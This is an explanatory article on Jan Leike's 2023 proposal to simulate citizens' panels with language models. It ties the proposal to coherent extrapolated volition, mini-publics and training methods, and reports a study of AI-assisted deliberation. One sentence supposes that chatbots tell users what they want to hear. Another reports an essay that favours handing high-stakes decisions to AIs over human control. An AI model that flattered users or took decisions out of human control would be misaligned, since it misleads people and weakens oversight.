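# Simulating Public Deliberation with Language Models to Give AI Society's Values

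## Background: extrapolated volition, citizens' panels and language models in early 2023

In March 2023, Jan Leike proposed simulated deliberative democracy, a method for deciding how an AI system should behave on questions where people's values differ. Leike was a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and worked on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want. In his scheme, people discuss contested questions, a language model learns to imitate them, and copies of the model then discuss questions that no human panel will get to. Leike saw this as a practical step toward coherent extrapolated volition, an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004 about what a very powerful AI should do. The scheme combines that idea with the citizens' panels that public bodies have convened since the 1970s and the methods developers were using to train language models in early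 2023.

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) starts with choices that chatbots already faced, such as whether to refuse a racist joke or what to say to someone who asks about abortion. Leike expected AI systems to face harder ones later, such as which scientific research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. These are value questions, meaning that reasonable people with the same information can still disagree about them because they care about different things. The definition usually excludes mathematics problems and plain matters of fact, but it can include questions that need expertise. For example, deciding whether to approve a drug requires considerable knowledge of pharmacology, but someone must also weigh rare deaths against relief for many patients.

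Refusing to answer is also a way of answering, so somebody has to decide what a chatbot does. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers whom or what a future AI should ultimately obey. The candidates he lists are its parent company, the government, a written specification, the moral law as the AI understands it, the average person, and the extrapolated volition of humankind.

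### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what task people should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrong and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. In a sense, Fred wanted box B all along, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting "volition". To find a person's volition, one imagines an altered version of that person, such as a Fred who knows where the diamond is, and works out what that version would choose.

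Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, to the extent that the resulting wishes agree.

Fred's boxes illustrate "knew more". To illustrate "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, the person would see a much simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to mean thinking better.

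"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If he had less hatred in him, he would reject the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" accounts for people's influence on each other. People form their views in company, so a forecast of what they would come to want can't treat each person as if they had grown up alone.

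The altered people may still disagree, and the word "coherent" refers to how the AI should handle this. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open. Where wishes conflict, Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the AI should not fill our lives with it, but should perhaps stop people from destroying it. Later in the same essay, he gave these rules less weight. He thought they suited a pleasant world humanity might choose to live in, but that a starting procedure that insisted on compromise could block large improvements to itself.

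The definition ends by referring to itself: "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The first half gives Fred a say in which of his desires count before anyone works out what he wants overall. The second half allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky called the version that programmers write the "initial dynamic". It only has to be good enough to work out what people would prefer in its place, which might be something other than CEV, or no such AI at all.

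He used three terms for the ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- Spread is unpredictability. Perhaps the most anyone can forecast is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he did not.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, which makes the distance short. At medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

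When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also thought that one human helping another should stay at short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky did not hold a superintelligence to the same limit, because a machine that politely warned Fred and then carried out his literal orders could be deadly.

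Two of Yudkowsky's motives matter for what Leike proposed nineteen years later. The first was to allow for moral change: people once treated slavery as normal, and Yudkowsky assumed that some present practice will look as bad to our descendants, so he did not want to fix today's opinions in an AI forever. The second was fairness. He thought the programmers of such an AI are ordinary people who deserve no more say than anyone else, so he looked for a way to let humanity decide.

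The 2004 essay gives no method for extrapolating volition. The AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. Yudkowsky thought that the complicated part required a generally intelligent AI and was beyond ordinary programming. His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves CEV for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets, and nobody in early 2023 was in that position.

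### Mini-publics

Political scientists had been working on a similar but more modest question. In *Forms of Mini-Publics*, Escobar and Elstub ask how the public would deal with an issue if people had the time and resources to learn about it and deliberate. Their answer is the mini-public, a small, randomly selected group of citizens who are given time to learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. They trace the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called his version a "minipopulus".

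Organizers draw names by lot from an electoral roll or a similar list, and pay those who take part. A stewarding committee, ideally with members from opposing sides, checks that the evidence is balanced. Participants first read briefing material and question experts and advocates. They then talk in small groups, where a neutral facilitator keeps the loudest from taking over, and finally write recommendations or vote. In one variety, the deliberative poll, participants make no joint decision. Organizers instead survey them before and after the discussions to measure how much their opinions changed.

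People selected at random can decline the invitation, which can skew the group. According to the *FAQ* of Bürgerrat, a German website on citizens' assemblies, 71.5% of the people who responded to the lottery for an assembly on nutrition by applying had a degree, compared with 26.3% of the population. The organizers corrected for this with a second selection that matched the group to the population on education and other traits, but such matching works only on traits that are measured.

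Escobar and Elstub estimate that a citizens' jury, in which 12 to 25 people meet for two to five days, costs £10,000 to £30,000, and that a deliberative poll costs about £200,000. Česnulaitytė's chapter of *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* draws on a database kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, and gives higher averages of roughly €67,000 for a jury or panel and €1.8 million for a citizens' assembly, a larger body that can sit for months. *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*, from Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000. The estimates differ because they cover different designs, and Leike's figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a reasonably representative panel is consistent with them.

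Such sums are affordable for a national question about climate policy or electoral reform, but they are also why mini-publics remain rare. OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 of them across 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with a little over 80,000 randomly selected participants. They have become more frequent since the mid-2000s, and Germany alone launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026), another Bürgerrat page. But Leike was thinking of millions of value questions. At the average price of a jury, putting one million questions to juries would cost about €67 billion. Each would also take weeks or months, and he wanted at least a provisional answer within minutes.

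### Training a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), published three weeks before Leike's proposal, describes two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Given "instead of turning left, she turned", it should predict "right". From billions of sentences, it learns grammar, many facts, some reasoning, and the prejudices of the people who wrote them. It also encounters a wide range of opinions, so a pre-trained model can often continue a passage in the manner of whoever seems to be writing, an ability Leike's proposal relies on.

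The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to narrow down how the model behaves. By early 2023, developers had several ways to do this.

Imitation learning is the most direct way to train a model. Developers record people doing something and train the model to reproduce it. For a conversation, the model receives the text up to some point and predicts the next words, and developers then adjust it slightly to make the person's actual words more likely. After enough examples, it produces similar conversations. It also copies people's mistakes, and nobody has to say which parts were good.

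Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on human judgments of its answers instead of on demonstrations. The model writes several answers to the same request, and human reviewers rate or rank them. A second model learns to predict those judgments. Developers then adjust the first model, over many rounds of trial and error, toward answers that the second one scores highly. Reviewers can therefore reward an answer that they could not have written themselves. The weakness is that the first model is trained on predicted judgments, which can differ from those the reviewers would make.

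OpenAI gave its reviewers written guidelines. Some were specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as advice to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. Because the company could not foresee every request, it relied on the model to generalize from the cases that reviewers had rated. The model therefore answered many value questions by extrapolating from answers to other questions, without any person having considered the result.

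Anthropic, a rival company, had published a different approach, called Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Its engineers write a constitution, a list of principles for the model's answers. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes one principle: "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and an AI then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Those choices replace many of the human ratings. A constitution states the model's values in a text short enough to read, which makes it an obvious thing for the public to help write. Leike agreed that a democratic process could draft one, but he pointed out that no such process could judge every example to which the model applies it, and in hard cases a word like "harmless" leaves most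 of the decision open.

### One person or everyone

None of these methods determines whose behavior, ratings or principles to use. Leike separated that question from the problem of aligning one AI system to one human, which his own research had dealt with. He thought this simplified problem still captured much of what is new and difficult about alignment. It remained his main job. By July 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever were leading an OpenAI team that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

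An AI aligned to an individual speaks that person's language, works within their view of the world and adapts to their preferences. Aligning an AI to a group means deciding what people may use it for and how it behaves by default. These decisions apply to every user and sometimes override what a particular user wants. They also require someone to first find out what the group prefers, which is not mainly a technical problem.

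Giving everyone an AI to their own taste would solve the first problem but not the second. OpenAI was planning more customization at the time, but it accepted that there would always be some bounds on the system's behavior and that defining them was the hard part. In 2004, Yudkowsky had considered a more extreme version, in which the AI grants each individual their own extrapolated wish, but he rejected it as a starting point. Somebody would still have to write the rules for how one person's wishes affect another's and for who counts as a person, and individuals acting separately could not change those rules afterward.

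Leike complained that, in practice, technology companies were making most of the group decisions on their own. Employees of OpenAI, where he worked, wrote the content policy on what its models could say and do, and trained the models to follow it. They often disagreed with one another about the details and about how restrictive to be, which he thought was natural because these were questions of value. OpenAI had publicly conceded much the same a few weeks earlier, when it wrote that setting all the bounds by itself would break a commitment in its charter to avoid undue concentration of power. Leike also worried that, if nothing changed, commercial incentives might come to settle these questions in favor of whatever made the most money.

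## How the 2023 proposal works, from recorded discussions to simulated panels

Leike offered the scheme as a personal idea for discussion and said it did not represent OpenAI's views or plans. He noted that he was not a social scientist and that several academic fields had important things to say on the subject. He wanted a scheme that a company could build in the medium term and that would clearly improve on existing practice. His earlier post *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) describes that practice. OpenAI hired reviewers over the internet and, for sensitive subjects such as toxic language, reweighted their rankings using demographic information the reviewers had supplied. Leike called this "just slightly better than the laziest thing we could do".

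The 2023 proposal has four steps. Developers collect questions about values, record people deliberating about them, train a language model to imitate each of those people, and have copies of the model deliberate about new questions. Each copy is a simulated participant, and a group of them is a simulated mini-public.

Leike imagined that this could lead to an "I object to this response" button beside every ChatGPT answer. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public, which would decide whether the answer was appropriate. Suppose Ana is writing a speech for her brother's wedding to a Scottish woman. She asks ChatGPT for a joke about Scots being careful with money, and it refuses because the joke relies on a national stereotype. Ana is sure the bride's family would laugh, so she presses the button.

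### Collecting the questions

The first step turns ordinary chatbot conversations into a list of value questions that need answers now. Leike would hire people to read the conversations and flag those where the chatbot might say something controversial, where the content policy is unclear, or where people might dispute the chatbot's default behavior. Ana's request is a case of unclear policy, because a policy can forbid hateful content and allow humor without settling which of the two covers a mild joke at a wedding. Developers would then choose from the flagged conversations a varied set of difficult questions whose answers would teach the model the most.

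Leike kept these questions separate from customization, which he wanted to make as easy as possible within certain bounds. If Ana could set her chatbot to allow ruder humor, she might have no reason to object, but the setting's limits and default would still be value questions.

He did not expect any particular trouble here, but this step gives some influence to the people who flag conversations. If an answer seems obviously right to all of them, nobody will deliberate about it, even if the answer would offend people elsewhere.

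### Recording the discussions

Developers then pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about the questions. They record the discussions, the participants' exchanges with AI assistants, and the resulting decisions.

In Leike's account, participants have to learn about the question and discuss it with each other. He wanted AI to do as much of the intellectual work as possible so that people could concentrate on what they value. An AI system would research each question and write a neutral, Wikipedia-style briefing that covers competing arguments and any scientific uncertainty. For the wedding joke, it might cover research on whether jokes about stereotypes encourage discrimination, and what Scottish people have said about this one. Participants would read the briefing, question an AI assistant, discuss the question and then explain how they would decide. Another AI system could act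 as facilitator and help them understand each other, without judging anyone or taking a side.

In a simpler version without discussion, each person would form an opinion alone and write it down, and developers would combine the results. Leike expected discussion to matter because it lets people question each other's views and find out which compromises are feasible. For example, someone who opposes all jokes about nationality might accept one if the chatbot first asks who will hear it, but would learn of this option only if another participant suggested it.

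Leike thought the main problem here was the AI assistance. He admitted that the assistants of early 2023 were not truthful enough for the job, though he was optimistic that they soon would be. He also granted that the real Wikipedia is not fully neutral, since it leans toward the views of the groups that moderate it. People who know nothing about a subject may not even know what to ask, so an assistant has to start them off somewhere. Leike wondered how it could do so without influencing their final decision, but he had no solution. He suggested that developers work to reduce the assistants' biases, but he assigned nobody to check the evidence, as a stewarding committee does in an ordinary mini-public.

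### Background texts

The people who take this paid work will differ from the people whom the technology affects. Leike wanted developers to document as much as possible about who the participants were, so that later simulations could allow for the difference. Each participant would write a background text, a page or two about what might influence their views, such as their upbringing, political leanings, firm moral beliefs and formative events. Given this text, the model should express that person's opinion on a new subject with as little further prompting as possible.

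Suppose one of the recorded participants is Tom, whose parents moved from Poland to England. His classmates mocked his surname, and he later spent ten years running a comedy club. He thinks friends can joke about almost anything, but he dislikes the idea of a company producing such jokes by the million. A demographic label might describe him as a 41-year-old white British man with a degree, but that label fits many men who disagree with Tom, and with each other, about the wedding joke. Leike preferred background texts because opinions vary so much within a demographic group that membership is a poor guide to what someone thinks. OpenAI's reweighting had the same weakness, since a company that gives more weight to its few Scottish reviewers treats them as typical of all Scots.

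Background texts give more detail about each participant than demographic labels do, but they make it harder to tell whether the whole panel is representative. Organizers can use demographic labels to match a panel to the population, whereas no census counts the people who share Tom's mixture of experiences. Leike mentioned that developers could assemble panels by clustering, in which a program sorts similar items into groups that nobody has defined beforehand. He did not know how to make sure that the resulting panel would represent humanity as it is now.

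### Training the imitations

In the third step, developers use imitation learning to fine-tune a pre-trained language model on the recordings. When the model predicts Tom's next words, it receives his background text and the discussion so far. Every example includes a background text, so the model learns how people's histories relate to their opinions. It should reply differently when developers replace Tom's text with another person's, so one model can simulate the whole panel.

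The usual training on human ratings tends to lose such differences because it favors the answer most popular among the reviewers, so the result depends heavily on who they are. In his July 2023 interview with AXRP, Leike recalled that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, told one of the same five or so jokes whenever someone asked for one. A model that learns to answer as Tom when given Tom's background text should be able to keep unpopular opinions as well as popular ones.

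Leike described this step as the most technical, but relatively simple if developers are careful with the data. His confidence came partly from what models learn in pre-training. He told AXRP that a model trained on everything a person had ever said would still not have learned all their thoughts, but would probably be quite good at predicting what they would say about a new situation. A page or two of background and a few recorded discussions are much less than everything a person has said, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about people in general.

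That general knowledge includes harmful stereotypes. For example, a model might assume that a Scottish participant cares a lot about money. Leike thought fine-tuning could weaken the stereotypes but that overcoming them would take a lot of work. He also thought it would be hard to simulate people learning about a new subject and changing their minds during a discussion. Language models in 2023 could use information from earlier in a text, but he did not think this matched what happens when people discuss a difficult subject in depth.

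### Three ways to measure success

Leike considered three ways to test the imitations. The cheapest is prediction loss, which measures how badly the model predicts recorded discussions that it did not see in training. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a passage of N tokens, the loss is

−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | background text, all earlier tokens),

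where p is the probability that the model gave to the token the person actually used. The loss is low when the model found the person's words likely.

Leike did not find this measure very useful, because it mostly tracks small choices of wording, while he cared about the overall spirit of a person's values and deliberation. If Tom wrote "I'd allow it" and the model predicted "Fine by me", the loss rises although the decision is the same. More seriously, the loss can stay low when the model gets the decision wrong. Suppose the model predicts Tom's 200-token statement well except for the word "not", to which it gives a probability of 1%. That word reverses Tom's decision but adds only about 0.02 to the average loss.

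Participants can also judge their own imitations. Tom would read what the model says when it plays him, rate how well this represents his values and way of deliberating, and compare different versions. Leike saw this as a measure of how well represented people feel, which is a little different from accuracy. For example, Tom might highly rate an imitation that is more eloquent and consistent than he is.

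The third test is to give the same question to a real mini-public and a simulated one and compare their decisions. Leike thought this test came closest to measuring what matters most, because a simulated mini-public should decide as much like a real one as possible. It is also the most expensive, since every comparison requires real people to deliberate in full.

The expense limits how much anyone could learn from this test. Suppose real mini-publics cost $200,000 each and developers run 20 of them on yes-or-no questions. If the simulation matches 16 of their answers, its measured accuracy is 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Guessing would give 50%, so the developers would have spent $4 million without learning whether the simulation is excellent or only a little better than guessing. Two real mini-publics might also disagree about the wedding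 joke, so developers would have to repeat some questions with new people to find out how much agreement is possible.

### Running a simulated panel

When Ana presses the button, the system picks a set of background texts and starts a copy of the model for each. The copies read her conversation with ChatGPT and deliberate much as the recorded people did, with the same kinds of assistants and tools. An aggregation rule then combines their views into a single verdict. Leike named several candidates for this rule, including different kinds of voting and discussion until the participants reach a compromise. The panel might decide, for example, that ChatGPT should have written a gentle joke and suggested that Ana try it on the bride first.

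Ana can open a separate page to read the whole discussion and join in. If the verdict goes against ChatGPT's answer, the company can send the case to human reviewers and then use it in training. The company could also keep everything private and delete the discussion afterward.

Leike wanted anyone to be able to challenge an AI's decisions without giving extra influence to the people who complain most or hold their views most strongly. The button partly achieves this, because Ana's objection starts a review but her opinion gets no extra weight in the verdict. However, the people who press the button still determine which answers a panel reviews. In Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, there is no button, and the AI simulates a debate whenever it meets an interesting question, perhaps several times in one conversation. This would cover answers that no user objects to, but the AI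 couldn't reply until each debate finished, and Leike expected simulated deliberation to take minutes or hours.

The model may also go wrong on questions unlike those in its training data, so Leike wanted real people to keep checking some of the results. He pointed out that these checks only work well if the background texts belong to real people who could hold the same discussion themselves.

This condition conflicts with one of the scheme's attractions, which is that a simulated panel can include people no recruiter could find. Leike's example was an Asian transgender man who was born in Sweden in the 1950s and loves Greg Egan's science fiction books. If no such man exists, nobody can say whether the model has played him correctly. Invented participants may make the panel more diverse, but they also make it harder to check. Leike expected mistakes to become rarer with larger models and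 more data, but he thought performance could always be worse for very unusual opinions and unfamiliar situations.

Developers can test how much a verdict depends on who is on the panel by running the same question again with different background texts. If nine panels out of ten would allow Ana's joke, the choice of participants matters little. If only five would, the verdict depends on that choice, and the company should not present it as the public's view. Few organizers of real mini-publics could afford to repeat them this often. But all ten simulated panels run on the same model, so they could agree because they share the same mistake.

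### What it would cost

Leike described the simulation as a much cheaper approximation of human decision-making and democratic institutions, and said he did not mean to replace either. He thought people should always be involved in important decisions, through real mini-publics or other democratic bodies. The simulation was for the huge number of smaller decisions, like the one about Ana's joke, that no such body has time to consider.

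A real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Leike estimated that one dollar would pay for a simulated deliberation that would take people tens of hours. He based this on a calculation that gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had just begun to sell to developers, was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest human typists earning the US minimum wage.

The Decoder (2023) reported that the model cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, and Leike's estimate can be reconstructed from that price. One dollar bought 500,000 tokens, or about 375,000 words. Someone typing 200 words a minute would need about 31 hours to type that many, and would earn about $227 at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

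This calculation covers only the text that the model writes, but developers also paid for the text it read. Before each turn, a simulated participant has to read its background text and the discussion so far. Suppose ten hours of talk consisted of 600 turns of 200 tokens each, and each participant had a background text of 1,300 tokens. Writing the turns would cost 24 cents, but the total would be about $74 because the growing discussion would be reread before every turn. In practice, gpt-3.5-turbo could only take in about 4,000 tokens at once, so developers would have had to summarize the earlier discussion, which would have lowered the cost but lost some detail.

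Even $74 is a tiny fraction of the price of a real mini-public, so Leike's argument still holds after the correction. Checking the simulations could cost more than running them. If developers checked one verdict in every thousand against a real mini-public's, at $200,000 each, the average cost of a verdict would rise by $200. A million verdicts would then cost about $274 million, compared with $200 billion for a million real mini-publics. Developers would also have to pay for the original recordings, for which Leike gave no estimate.

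### Leike's own assessment

Leike listed four advantages and six drawbacks. The first advantage was speed, although he warned that many value questions need more than a short discussion and could take a lot of computing power. The second was transparency. Unless a question involves private information, operators can publish the whole discussion, and anyone can check whether it dealt fairly with views like their own. Ana could write her own background text, add a simulated version of herself and see whether the verdict changes. She could also try a different voting method or mix of participants.

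Another advantage is that simulated participants can consider confidential or highly technical information that would be difficult to share with a group of citizens. But the model would then have to predict how people would respond to facts they have never learned, which is harder to check than a prediction about an ordinary conversation.

Finally, developers could make simulated participants more cooperative than the people they imitate. A simulated Tom could patiently discuss a subject that makes the real Tom very uncomfortable, or compromise with people he would normally avoid. This is an idealization, a deliberate change to the simulated person or setting. Leike acknowledged that it reduces fidelity, which is how closely a simulated participant matches what the real person would say and decide. He saw a similar problem with making participants smarter. They might reach better decisions,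 but people's values tend to change as they become more educated and think more critically. He considered improving participants' thinking without changing their values a very important long-term challenge.

Two of the six drawbacks were the stereotypes and the difficulty of simulating people who change their minds. Another was that a bad aggregation rule could spoil the result of a good discussion. Leike also worried about responsibility. If a verdict causes harm, investigators can read the discussion to find out where it went wrong, but they have nobody to blame because no person made the decision. They can only fix the system, update its training data and change its settings. This may excuse the developers too easily, since they chose the background texts and the aggregation rule, and decided to act on the verdict.

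A democratic procedure can also produce a silly result. Leike alluded to Boaty McBoatface, the winner of a 2016 British online poll to name a research ship.

Leike's remaining drawback was that the process would not actually include most people, although most citizens never sit on a real mini-public either. Part of the appeal of a real mini-public is that anyone might be selected for it, and a simulated one cannot offer that, but it may do better at including people who resemble a given citizen.

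He then judged the scheme by the nine criteria for collecting society's values that he had set out six months earlier in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*

| Criterion | What Leike asked for in 2022 | How he judged the scheme in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | All groups can give meaningful input, across cultures, languages, incomes and ages | Very good, because it can simulate even subgroups that do not exist |
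| Fairness | No favoring of elites or individuals | Depends mostly on the aggregation rule and the choice of background texts |
| Representation | Every human has equal power over the outcome | Poor in direct terms, because the recorded people have far more influence than others; possibly good indirectly |
| Incentive alignment | Independence from any technology company or single country | Depends on who builds it |
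| Legitimacy | Works within existing rules and institutions | A major drawback, because people do not really take part and most do not understand the technology |
| Adaptability | Keeps up with changing values | Good, because developers can repeat the first three steps |
| Transparency | Anyone can see how the process works | Good, except for private questions |
| Simplicity | Most people can understand it well | Not very simple, but a small, well-staffed team could build it |
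| Practicality | Does not take decades to set up | Good, because existing models seemed adequate for a prototype |

The scheme did well on two of these criteria partly because Leike had relaxed them. In 2022, simplicity meant that most people could understand the process, but in 2023 he asked whether a small team could build it. Inclusivity had required groups to give meaningful input, and he had written that talking to people from every subgroup of humanity would be a critical part of the process, but when a model invents a member of a subgroup, that subgroup has given no input.

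On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander questioned the scheme's adaptability, complaining that it ties the whole future to the opinions of a dozen ordinary people from 2025. He also doubted that those people would let the AI update its values later. But in Leike's version, the simulated participants cannot veto updates, because developers can record new people whenever they choose. The values would become fixed only if the developers could no longer retrain the system or no longer wanted to.

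Leike ended by asking whether he would accept the process if he did not know what position in society he would occupy. He answered that it depended heavily on the alternatives. He saw a warning sign in using technology to solve a social problem that technology created, and said people without technical knowledge might well be skeptical. He thought they would at least be able to inspect the scheme, making it much more transparent than what most technology companies were doing, though he admitted that this was not a high standard. If the scheme worked, people could learn to trust it as evidence of its success built up. Four months later, he told AXRP that eliciting society's values in a fair and legitimate way still involved many important open problems.

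## What the proposal takes from extrapolated volition and what it leaves out

Leike presented his scheme as a step toward coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but he wanted the simulated participants to represent the values humanity has now. Because of this aim, the scheme differs from CEV in several ways.

Leike also compared the scheme with the moral parliament, a thought experiment in which delegates for rival moral theories make decisions together. A moral parliament assumes that philosophers' theories can predict what people care about when they answer a value question. Leike again preferred to copy how actual people approach the question.

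When Yudkowsky later restated CEV, he imagined people who know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does. Leike's simulated participants instead get a briefing, an assistant they can question, and minutes or hours of discussion.

### Four conditions and their substitutes

Leike replaces "knew more" with an AI that researches the question and briefs the participants. When participants lack facts, this works much as it does for Fred, who only needs to hear which box holds the diamond. A simulated Tom might allow Ana's joke until he reads in the briefing that many Scots are tired of it.

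The model's pre-training covers far more than Tom knows, so it is hard to control what information the simulated Tom uses. If he cites pharmacology that the real Tom never learned, developers who wanted a faithful copy have accidentally made an idealized one.

As a version of "thought faster", Leike suggested that developers let the model compute for longer when it plays a participant. He also suggested asking it to pretend to be a smarter, more thoughtful and more engaged person. The simulated Tom could, for instance, write private notes and look for objections to his own view before he speaks. Leike also expected AI assistance to uncover compromises that people had not thought of or had dismissed too quickly. In Ana's case, one such compromise might be a joke in which her brother turns out to be the careful one with money.

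Leike's proposal replaces Yudkowsky's condition that people "had grown up farther together" with discussion. This would change people much less, because the simulated participants discuss one question and then stop, while Yudkowsky had in mind people who influence each other as they mature. Yudkowsky also expected CEV to leave out some social influences, and thought it might not include a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Imitation learning has no step that filters out social influences, so if the recorded participants gave way to whoever sounded most confident, the simulated ones will too. Leike filters earlier, by choosing to record people who are trying to make an informed decision and find a compromise, instead of imitating social conversation in general.

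The proposal keeps "were more the people we wished we were" only as an optional push toward cooperation, which Leike admitted reduces fidelity. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to include both what is human, meaning what we are, and what is "humane", meaning what we wish we were. In Leike's scheme, the developers decide that Tom should be more patient and more willing to compromise, without asking him what kind of person he wishes he were. If Tom thinks his stubbornness about free speech is the best thing about him, the push takes him further from the person he wants to be. Developers could reduce this problem by asking people to describe in their background texts how they would like to change.

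### An experiment on AI help

If AI assistants are to provide the "knew more" part of extrapolated volition, talking to one should change people's views in roughly the way that good information and organized discussion do. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this on real people, using the opinion changes measured in deliberative polls as the standard.

The researchers took the results of four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, on 65 proposals about taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters were to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and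 after the conversation.

The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change for each proposal with the change in the earlier poll and found a positive relation for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). They found no such relation among the people who had talked about travel, so the effect seems to come from discussing the topic.

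However, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of how widely they vary, had fallen by 0.13. After the conversations it rose by about 0.1, although this was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but their data do not confirm this.

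The results support giving participants an AI assistant, as long as they also talk to each other. An assistant seems to partly meet the condition that people "knew more", but it does little to meet the condition that they "had grown up farther together". The evidence is limited to Americans and short conversations, and similar average changes can have different causes. The six models also had very similar effects. This reduces the concern that one company's assistant would push participants in its own direction, though all six could share a bias.

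### Moral change at human speed

Leike recognized that a full version of CEV would have to simulate intellectual and moral progress, with simulated people who update their views over time. He deliberately left this out and proposed that developers wait until real people had changed their minds, then record new deliberations and retrain the model. He acknowledged that moral progress would be slow, because it could go no faster than it does among real people.

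Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this wait. He wrote that under CEV, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If someone had built Leike's system in the United States in 1800, a faithful simulation of the white voters of many states would have approved of slavery and passed every test of fidelity. The system would have kept approving of slavery until enough people changed their minds.

Yudkowsky's discussion of 1800 shows why it is hard to act on a forecast of moral progress. He thought even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have questioned abolition if it led there. They would have mistaken an accurate forecast of America in 2000 for a malfunction. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. He also asked whether people in the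 past should have a veto over the future, but did not settle the question.

Leike's scheme gives people living now that veto. Nobody has to trust a machine's forecast of moral progress, but the system will accept any practice that most people accept today, even if later generations judge it badly.

Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest essay for Forethought, argues for nearly the opposite policy, in which people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The essay presents this as much better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control. Leike's scheme also avoids locking in values, but it lets only people change them.

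Even that may be too simple, because AI can influence the people whose views are supposed to change. If a chatbot trained on the verdicts of 2023 discusses ethics with millions of users, it helps form the opinions that developers record ten years later. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that this influence could be large. The new recordings might then show less moral change than would have happened without the chatbot, or change in a different direction.

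### Acting without agreement

An aggregation rule produces a verdict whether the vote is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Leike's scheme does not require people's wishes to agree before the system acts, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would stop when the extrapolation became too chaotic.

The difference is defensible for a chatbot. Ana needs an answer before the wedding, and the company can reverse a bad verdict about a joke. Yudkowsky was planning for a superintelligence whose mistakes might be permanent. The difference matters more for decisions such as which drugs to approve, yet Leike set no level of disagreement at which the system should stop. Developers could add one, for example by sending a question to a real mini-public whenever fewer than two-thirds of the simulated participants agree.

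The scheme also drops the last part of CEV's definition, which gives people a say in how the AI extrapolates them. Yudkowsky applied this even to people who reject the idea. If the AI predicted that humans would not want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul, the attempt would end. Tom has some influence in Leike's scheme, since he writes his own background text and can rate the imitations of him. But the developers decide how much extra knowledge, time and patience to give the simulated Tom, who cannot object to their choices.

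A panel could make those choices, because how far to idealize a person is itself a value question, but someone would still have to choose the panel's settings. CEV starts with the same problem because, as Yudkowsky wrote, "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

### Rerunning panels and measuring spread

Rerunning a question with different participants resembles measuring what Yudkowsky calls spread, or unpredictability, but a panel's verdict can change between runs even when there is no spread, and can stay the same despite a lot of it.

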